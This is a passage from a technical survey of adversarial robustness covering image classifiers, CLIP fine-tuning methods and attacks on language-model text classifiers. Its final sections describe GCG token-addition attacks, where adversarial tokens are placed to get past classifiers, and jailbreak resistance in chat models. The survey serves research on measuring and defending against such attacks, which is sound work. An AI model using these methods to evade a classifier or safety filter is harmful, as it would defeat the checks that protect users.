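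The same caution applies to the CIFAR-10 record of 75.28%, which was also measured with AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues' network, which has the same WideResNet-94-16 design but no MeanSparse step, has 93.7% standard accuracy and 73.7% robust accuracy. If an adapted attack lowered the MeanSparse result by 2.5 points, as it did on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy would be 72.8%, lower than without MeanSparse.

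### MixedNUTS

Another way to reduce the loss of standard accuracy is to combine a robust network with an ordinary one. In *MixedNUTS*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) do this without further training. Their method relies on their finding that many robust networks are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong, even when the correct answers are on attacked images and the mistakes are on unaltered ones.

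The mixture gives each class the probability

(1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

where α is at least one half. Bai and colleagues first replace the ordinary network's probabilities with 100% for its top class and zero for the rest, because ordinary networks are often extremely confident in wrong answers under attack. The robust network then decides the answer whenever its top class leads the runner-up by more than (1 − α)/α. Otherwise the ordinary network can overrule it.

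With α = 0.6, the required lead is 67 percentage points. Suppose an attack makes the ordinary network label a cat as a dog, while the robust network gives "cat" 85% and "dog" 10%. The mixture gives "cat" 0.6 × 85% = 51% and "dog" 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 46%, so the answer is still right. On an unaltered image of a cat, the robust network might wrongly give "dog" 50% and "cat" 30%. If the ordinary network is right, the mixture gives "cat" 58% and "dog" 30%.

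To make the mixture work better, Bai and colleagues widen the difference between the robust network's high-confidence and low-confidence answers. They rescale its class scores, push low scores towards zero, and raise the rest to a power. For instance, cubing turns scores of 2 and 1 into 8 and 1, but scores of 1 and 0.9 into 1 and 0.73. They set the three numbers that control this transformation by searching 512 combinations for the one that lets the ordinary network correct the most mistakes on unaltered images, while at least 98.5% (99% on ImageNet) of the robust network's correct answers under attack keep the required lead.

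The table compares the robust network alone with the mixture under an adapted version of AutoAttack. For each, it lists standard accuracy and then robust accuracy. The last column uses the earlier calculation of overall error to give the share of inputs an opponent would have to attack before the robust network alone became the better choice.

| Images | Robust network alone | MixedNUTS | Break-even share of attacked inputs |
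|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.27% / 71.07% | 95.19% / 69.71% | 59% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.22% / 42.67% | 83.08% / 41.80% | 90% |
| ImageNet | 78.92% / 59.56% | 81.48% / 58.50% | 71% |

(Bunzel credits MixedNUTS with a CIFAR-10 accuracy of 95.23%, which belongs to an earlier mixture by some of the same researchers, and credits the ImageNet figure of 81.48% to another group's model.)

On CIFAR-100, MixedNUTS lowers standard test error by 7.9 points but raises boundary error by 8.7, so adversarial risk rises slightly. On balance, an attacker can overturn every answer that the ordinary network corrects. This is a good trade-off for most users, but it doesn't make the classifier more robust.

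The robust accuracy of MixedNUTS seems more reliable than that of MeanSparse. Replacing the ordinary network's probabilities with 100% and zero also removes the gradient, but Bai and colleagues adapted their attack to this step. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was only 0.11 points lower under the adapted attack than in the leaderboard's AutoAttack run. Also, if the robust network stays correct by more than the required lead after every allowed change to the input, the ordinary network's output cannot change the mixture's answer.

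It is less clear how much the method improves on the balance that other methods can reach. The ordinary networks in the mixtures had extra training data, which accounts for some of the gain in standard accuracy. Bai and colleagues also found that mixtures of two TRADES networks did better than single TRADES networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and that a single network as large as the mixture did no better than a smaller single network. But they tested TRADES only at β = 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 6, leaving out the middle of the range, where Zhang and colleagues had found some of its best compromises. The vision transformer from Huang and colleagues, a single network, now matches the standard accuracy of MixedNUTS on CIFAR-10 and is 2.3 points more robust, although a new mixture could include it.

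Mixing lets a developer change the balance later. Choosing a new setting takes seconds once the attack results are stored, while TRADES requires training a new network for each value of β. The mixture can take as little as 25% more computation per image than the robust network alone.

### Whether the two measures rank robust models alike

A developer choosing among robust models may want to know whether the one with the highest standard accuracy is also the most robust. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, studied whether robust classifiers see categories as people do. They list the standard and robust accuracy of 21 robust ImageNet models, all tested on the same 1,000 images with a budget of 4 levels. Four are the models they studied most closely, and 17 are further models from RobustBench.

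The rank correlation between standard accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.73 for the 17 models and 0.79 for all 21, so the two measures agree fairly well. But in 38 of the 210 pairs of models, the one with higher standard accuracy has lower accuracy under AutoAttack. The table shows six of the models. Swin is a family of vision transformers, and ConvNeXt and Wide ResNet are convolutional networks.

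| Model | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet-50-2 (Chen, 2024) | 69.6% | 42.4% |
| ConvNeXt-S (Singh, 2023) | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B (Mo, 2022) | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| Swin-B (Xu, 2024) | 77.6% | 57.7% |
| Swin-L (Xu, 2024) | 79.0% | 61.4% |
| Swin-B (Rodríguez-Muñoz, 2024) | 79.1% | 53.1% |

The Swin-B from 2022 is 5.7 points more accurate than the Wide ResNet on unaltered images and 3.6 points less accurate under attack. With 1,000 images per model, treated as independent samples, the margins of error for these differences are about ±3.9 and ±4.3 points, so only the first difference exceeds sampling error. However, both models were tested on the same images, which usually makes a comparison more precise. The 3.6-point difference would be significant if only one of the two models was right on fewer than about a third of the attacked images, but that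 share can't be calculated from the published totals. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the difference is 6.1 points, which exceeds sampling error even for independent samples.

None of the 38 reversed pairs passes the stricter test on both measures under AutoAttack. But in 16 of them, the difference in robust accuracy is larger than its margin of error while the difference in standard accuracy is not. For example, the standard accuracies of the 2022 Swin-B and ConvNeXt-S differ by 0.3 points, or three images, and their robust accuracies by 14.8 points. The three Swin-B models in the table share a design, yet their robust accuracies range from 38.8% to 57.7%, so that variation must come largely from training.

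The CIFAR-100 leaderboard measures accuracy more precisely because it uses 10,000 images. Across its 38 models, the rank correlation between standard accuracy and the lowest known robust accuracy is 0.80. Here, some models have higher standard accuracy but lower robust accuracy than others, and both differences exceed sampling error. A WideResNet-34-10 trained with learnable boundary guided adversarial training has 70.25% standard and 27.16% robust accuracy, while a WideResNet-70-16 trained with a million generated images has 63.56% and 34.64%. Both differences are around 7 points, with margins of error of about 1.3.

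As with the earlier collections of ordinary networks, these correlations don't show that accuracy causes robustness, because the models differ in size, training data and recipe. Reznik and colleagues note that the larger models in their set tended to do better on both measures. When developers change only the balance between the two measures, as with β in TRADES or the settings of a mixture, a model that rises in one ranking falls in the other.

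Selection also affects the ImageNet figures. Reznik and colleagues took the 24 most robust models on the leaderboard and removed seven that were too closely related to the four they were studying, which left 17. One of the seven, MixedNUTS, would have had the highest standard accuracy in the set but not the highest robust accuracy.

On the ImageNet list, a Swin-L has both the highest standard accuracy (79.7%) and the highest robust accuracy (62.3%), so choosing by standard accuracy alone would have found the most robust model. On the CIFAR-100 list, it would have picked the predecessor of MixedNUTS, which has the highest standard accuracy (85.21%) but a robust accuracy 3.9 points below the highest on that list.

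## Larger and pretrained models: image-text and language classifiers

Most networks on the RobustBench leaderboard were trained on labelled images to recognise a fixed list of classes. Much of the recent fall in standard test error has come from larger networks and from pretraining, in which a network learns from a huge, general dataset before developers adapt it to a task. In tests so far, neither has reliably lowered adversarial risk unless training also included attacked inputs.

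### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of one network for images and one for text. Each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. OpenAI trained them on 400 million images with captions so that the embeddings of an image and its caption point in similar directions. CLIP can then classify images without labelled examples, which researchers call zero-shot classification:

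1. The user writes a text for each class, such as "A photo of a dog".
2. CLIP computes the embeddings of the image and of all the texts.
3. It calculates the cosine similarity between the image and each text, which is 1 if their embeddings point the same way.
4. It picks the class with the highest similarity.

Suppose embeddings have only two numbers, the text for "dog" is at (1, 0), the text for "cat" is at (0, 1), and an image is at (0.8, 0.6). The similarities are 0.8 and 0.6, so the answer is "dog". An opponent who can turn the image's embedding by slightly more than 8 degrees changes the answer to "cat". The perturbation budget still limits the change to the pixels, and most tests keep the texts fixed. (*Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) extends robust training to the text network.)

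### Fine-tuning CLIP against attacks

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which trains CLIP's image network further on attacked images. If s_k is the similarity between an attacked image and the text for class k, and y is the correct class, the loss is

L = −log( exp(s_y) / Σ exp(s_k) )

This is ordinary adversarial training with the class texts in place of a final layer. It raised robust accuracy by an average of more than 31 points across ImageNet and 15 other datasets.

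TeCoA adjusts the image network to the ImageNet class texts and can distort its response to others. Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, proposed a loss called FARE that uses neither labels nor texts. If φ is the network in training and φ₀ the original one, FARE minimises

max over x′ within ε of x of ‖φ(x′) − φ₀(x)‖²

The attacked image should have nearly the same embedding as the unaltered image had in the original CLIP. If it does, its similarity to any text also stays nearly the same. The fine-tuning took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP originally.

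Schlarmann and colleagues tested both methods on a large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks. They fine-tuned the model on ImageNet and also tested it on 13 other datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent and ℓ∞ budgets in units of 1/255.

| Method | Training budget | ImageNet, no attack | ImageNet, 4 levels | Other datasets, no attack | Other datasets, 2 levels | Other datasets, 4 levels |
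|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | none | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2 | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| TeCoA | 4 | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 2 | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| FARE | 4 | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

The original CLIP was pretrained on 400 million images but had no measurable robustness at these budgets. Its boundary error was as large as its standard accuracy.

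On ImageNet, TeCoA at 2 levels raised standard accuracy by 5.3 points and robust accuracy by 37.3 points. But unlike the original CLIP, it had trained on ImageNet labels. On the other datasets, its standard accuracy fell by 13.1 points. Accuracy dropped from 77.9% to 50.1% on car models and from 62.6% to 26.1% on satellite images.

FARE at 2 levels lost only 6.1 points on the other datasets and was almost as robust as TeCoA against changes of 2 levels. By the earlier calculation of overall error, FARE makes fewer mistakes than the original CLIP if an opponent attacks more than about 12% of images. For TeCoA, the threshold is 23%.

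The averages hide some failures. FARE's half-point lead over TeCoA when both are trained and tested at 4 levels comes from one dataset, PCAM, which divides tissue images into two classes. The FARE network is right on about 50% of these images with or without an attack, which is the accuracy it would get by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the two averages are 31.0% and 30.9%.

Many systems share CLIP's weakness because they contain its image network. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, which describe images and answer questions about them, use it unchanged but pair it with different language models. When Schlarmann and colleagues gave LLaVA images altered to mislead OpenFlamingo, its captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. With a FARE network in place of the original, LLaVA scored at least 108.8 on the same images. An opponent may therefore be able to mislead a system without access to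 it if the system shares a pretrained part with a public one.

### Fine-tuning methods from 2026

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaced ImageNet with a million captioned web images. Its method, AdvFLYP, keeps CLIP's original training task of matching each image with its own caption among the captions of other images, but attacks the images first. The full version adds penalties that keep the network's outputs close to those for unaltered images and to those of the original CLIP.

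They compared it with earlier methods on a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR extend TeCoA. All the methods trained with a budget of 1 level, and the table gives their average accuracy over 14 datasets at that budget.

| Method | No attack | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0% | 3.1% | 0.05% |
| FARE | 59.5% | 21.9% | 21.0% |
| TeCoA | 51.4% | 33.8% | 32.2% |
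| PMG-AFT | 54.3% | 35.9% | 33.9% |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3% | 37.9% | 0.07% |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8% | 39.2% | 37.7% |

AdvFLYP beats TeCoA by 4.5 points in standard accuracy and 5.6 points under AutoAttack, but its standard accuracy is still 6.2 points below the original CLIP's. It is robust only to very small changes. Its accuracy under AutoAttack falls to 20.4% for changes of up to 2 levels and 4.0% for changes of up to 4 levels, the usual ImageNet budget.

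TGA-ZSR has the second-highest accuracy under PGD but almost none under AutoAttack. Unless AutoAttack ran incorrectly on this network, the apparent robustness is gradient masking. Xing and colleagues average the results of three attacks, which gives TGA-ZSR a score of 25.4% and hides its near-zero accuracy under AutoAttack.

Some other recent comparisons rely on PGD in their main tables. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports that under 100 steps of PGD at 1 level, accuracy averaged over 15 datasets is 7.9% for the original CLIP and 30.9% for FARE. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) uses 20 steps and reports an average gain of 6.4% over FARE. It also finds that larger image networks do better on both measures after adversarial fine-tuning.

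Papers report gains of similar size over TeCoA. *AGFT* (2026) reports 4.4% higher standard accuracy and 8.1% higher robust accuracy across 15 datasets. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) trains with full captions. Compared with methods that train with category labels, it improves robust accuracy by about 12% for perturbations of 2 levels and 6.5% for perturbations of 4 levels.

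These recent results come from older pretrained networks. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (October 2026) still tests CLIP ViT-B/16 and CoCa, an image-text model from 2022. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) tests LLaVA and Llama 3.2 Vision, two models that answer questions about images. They lost accuracy at different rates as the attack budget grew, and higher standard accuracy did not always mean greater robustness.

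### Adversarial training from the start

In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images throughout pretraining, rather than adding robustness afterwards by fine-tuning. The training data were about a billion captioned images from the web. Adversarial training often takes five to ten times as much compute as ordinary training, so they began with small images and two PGD steps, and finished with larger images and four steps.

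Each cell of the table gives standard accuracy, followed by robust accuracy at 4 levels. ImageNet-A contains photographs that an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies. ObjectNet shows objects from unusual viewpoints and against unusual backgrounds, and ImageNet-R consists of drawings, cartoons and other artistic renderings.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
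| Original CLIP | 76.6% / 0% | 77.5% / 0% | 71.7% / 0% | 89.1% / 0% |
| TeCoA, trained at 4 levels | 74.9% / 42.5% | 19.8% / 3.0% | 39.6% / 13.1% | 74.4% / 41.9% |
| FARE, trained at 4 levels | 70.8% / 35.4% | 23.7% / 2.6% | 43.9% / 9.7% | 80.2% / 40.7% |
| ΔCLIP | 74.8% / 60.0% | 46.1% / 21.6% | 63.3% / 42.9% | 91.3% / 81.5% |

ΔCLIP's robust accuracy on ImageNet is close to the 62.3% of the Swin-L at the top of the earlier list, even though the Swin-L was trained specifically for ImageNet. On ImageNet-A and ObjectNet, ΔCLIP keeps far more standard accuracy than the fine-tuned models.

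Wang and colleagues describe the loss of standard accuracy as small or absent, but the comparison favours ΔCLIP, which is a larger network than the original CLIP (ViT-H against ViT-L) and was trained on more images with better captions. The fair reference would be an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same data, which the comparison does not include. Even with these advantages, ΔCLIP scores 31 points lower than the smaller CLIP on ImageNet-A.

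### Accuracy on shifted images is a separate measure

Natural distribution shift is a change in the source of the images, such as new viewpoints, drawings in place of photographs, or bad weather. Nobody chooses the change to defeat a particular classifier, so error on shifted images is an average over them, not a worst case. This error and adversarial risk are poor guides to each other. The original CLIP, for example, classifies 77.5% of ImageNet-A correctly, which few networks can do, but none of the same images after an attack at 4 levels.

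In ARES-Bench, Liu and colleagues compared a large vision transformer, ViT-L, trained only on ImageNet with one pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a set of 14 million images. Pretraining raised standard accuracy from 75.2% to 85.8% and the average score on seven sets of shifted or corrupted images from about 20% to 46%. But under AutoAttack, pretraining raised the accuracy of vision transformers and lowered that of Swin networks.

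Adversarial training often moved the two measures in opposite directions. An adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L had 60.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4 levels, where ordinary networks have almost none. But its accuracy on ImageNet-A was 14.1%, compared with 41.3% for the same network after ordinary training. It did better than the ordinarily trained network on sketches and artistic images, perhaps because adversarially trained networks rely more on shapes.

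*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) found the same separation on a larger scale. Across 204 ImageNet models, robustness to artificial changes, including adversarial ones, predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best. Only more varied training data improved robustness to several natural shifts. Better accuracy on naturally shifted images is therefore no evidence of lower adversarial risk.

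Pretraining might still help indirectly, by giving adversarial training a better starting point. Liu and colleagues tested this on ImageNet at a budget of 4 levels:

| Network | Starting weights | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-B | Random | 76.6% | 57.3% |
| Swin-B | Pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 77.5% | 57.4% |
| ViT-B | Random | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ViT-B | CLIP's image network | 69.0% | 42.8% |

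Starting from ImageNet-21K weights sped up training but hardly changed the result. Starting from CLIP made both measures worse. Liu and colleagues suggest that CLIP's image network had to be largely retrained once it was separated from the text network. TeCoA keeps the two networks together.

Increasing model size helped more consistently in adversarially trained networks, in line with the scaling laws described earlier. In ARES-Bench, moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152 raised standard accuracy from 67.0% to 72.4% and accuracy under AutoAttack from 34.1% to 46.7%. Boundary error fell by 7.2 points between these two networks and by 3.6 points between the small and large Swin networks.

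### What counts as an allowed change to text

Text has no pixel values to change slightly, so researchers need another kind of perturbation budget. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) let the opponent add a fixed number of tokens (words or parts of words), usually at the end, without changing the original text. Their main tests use ten tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible additions with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

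The correct label is less certain than under a small pixel budget, because ten added tokens can change a text's meaning. A film review that ends with "I was joking, I hated it" is no longer positive. Two of Howe and colleagues' tasks avoid this problem by instructing the classifier to ignore anything after the relevant words. For the other tasks, the researchers checked a random sample of attacked texts by hand and otherwise assumed that the label stayed the same.

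That assumption is most doubtful when the label is a matter of judgement. In one task, the classifier decides which of two conversations with an AI assistant is more harmless. One published example adds "They say you're too moronic" after the second conversation, which had the more harmless label. With those words added, a reader could reasonably choose the first conversation instead. If the classifier did the same, its correct answer would count as a mistake, as happens with some altered images.

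### Model size and attacks on text classifiers

Howe and colleagues turned two families of language models into classifiers by replacing the output layer and training each model on 20,000 examples. The Pythia classifiers range from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and the Qwen2.5 classifiers from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. The table gives accuracy on unaltered text for the smallest and largest model of each family.

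| Task | The classifier decides | Pythia | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | whether an email is spam | 98.0% → 99.0% | 99.5% → 99.5% |
| IMDB | whether a film review is positive | 86.1% → 95.5% | 95.0% → 96.5% |
| Helpful | which of two conversations is more helpful | 60.9% → 60.9% | 67.0% → 71.0% |
| Harmless | which of two conversations is more harmless | 59.4% → 68.8% | 66.8% → 71.0% |
| PasswordMatch | whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% → 99.5% | not tested |
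| WordLength | which of two words is longer | 87.6% → 96.0% | not tested |

They report the attack success rate, which is the share of correct answers that an attack overturns. It equals boundary error divided by standard accuracy, so

measured adversarial error = standard error + standard accuracy × attack success rate

On film reviews, both measures improved with model size. The main attack, the gradient-based GCG, overturned nearly all of the smallest Pythia model's correct answers but fewer than 20% of the largest model's. Measured adversarial error therefore fell from almost 100% to less than 24%.

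The other tasks do not show the same pattern. On spam, the attack succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. On WordLength, standard error fell from 12.4% for the smallest model to 4.0% for the largest, but the attack success rate did not fall. Larger Qwen2.5 models seemed somewhat more robust on film reviews and Harmless, but not on spam, and the trend on Helpful was unclear.

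None of these rates is a good estimate of adversarial risk. Howe and colleagues stopped the attack after two or ten rounds, depending on the task, to keep the success rates away from 0% and 100%. The success rate rose smoothly as they used more computing power, so a longer attack would succeed on many texts where a short one failed. The attack needed more rounds to reach the same success rate against larger Pythia models. Increasing a model's size may therefore make harmful additions harder to find without making them much rarer.

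Howe and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5 chat models would refuse harmful requests under attack. Each larger model resisted better than the next smaller one. But the models had already received safety training, so size alone may not explain the trend.

Pythia dates from 2023 and Qwen2.5 from 2024, so the results do not cover the much more capable language models of late 2026. The attack also uses gradients, so an attacker without access to a model's weights could not run it directly on that model.

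### Adversarial training on text

Howe and colleagues then trained the classifiers in rounds. In each round they attacked 200 more examples, added them to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 texts drawn from that pool and the unaltered training set. After five rounds, the attack success rate on several tasks had fallen from over 90% to under 20%. With more rounds it fell below 5% for models of all sizes.

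Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, whereas accuracy on unaltered images fell. One likely reason is that the opponent can add tokens but can't remove the evidence in the original text. A text classifier can therefore learn to ignore the added tokens without losing anything useful, while an image classifier has to give up fragile patterns that help on ordinary images. Small losses on text could also have gone undetected, because the evaluation used only 500 texts, which gives a margin of error of about ±4 points at 70% accuracy.

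The low success rates depend on where the opponent may add tokens. Models trained against tokens added at the end also resisted BEAST, a weaker attack that adds tokens in the same place. When the attack added tokens nine tenths of the way through the text, large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. No model reliably resisted tokens added at the beginning, so a spammer who can choose where to add them could still get past these models.

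Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training to reach a given robustness, but they used more computing power to get there. They kept any initial advantage over smaller models without extending it. At every size tested, if attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, the attacker gained. The attacker's gain shrank as models grew, and Howe and colleagues suggest that the defender could eventually gain instead. This extrapolates from models of at most 12 billion parameters and assumes that neither side finds a better method.
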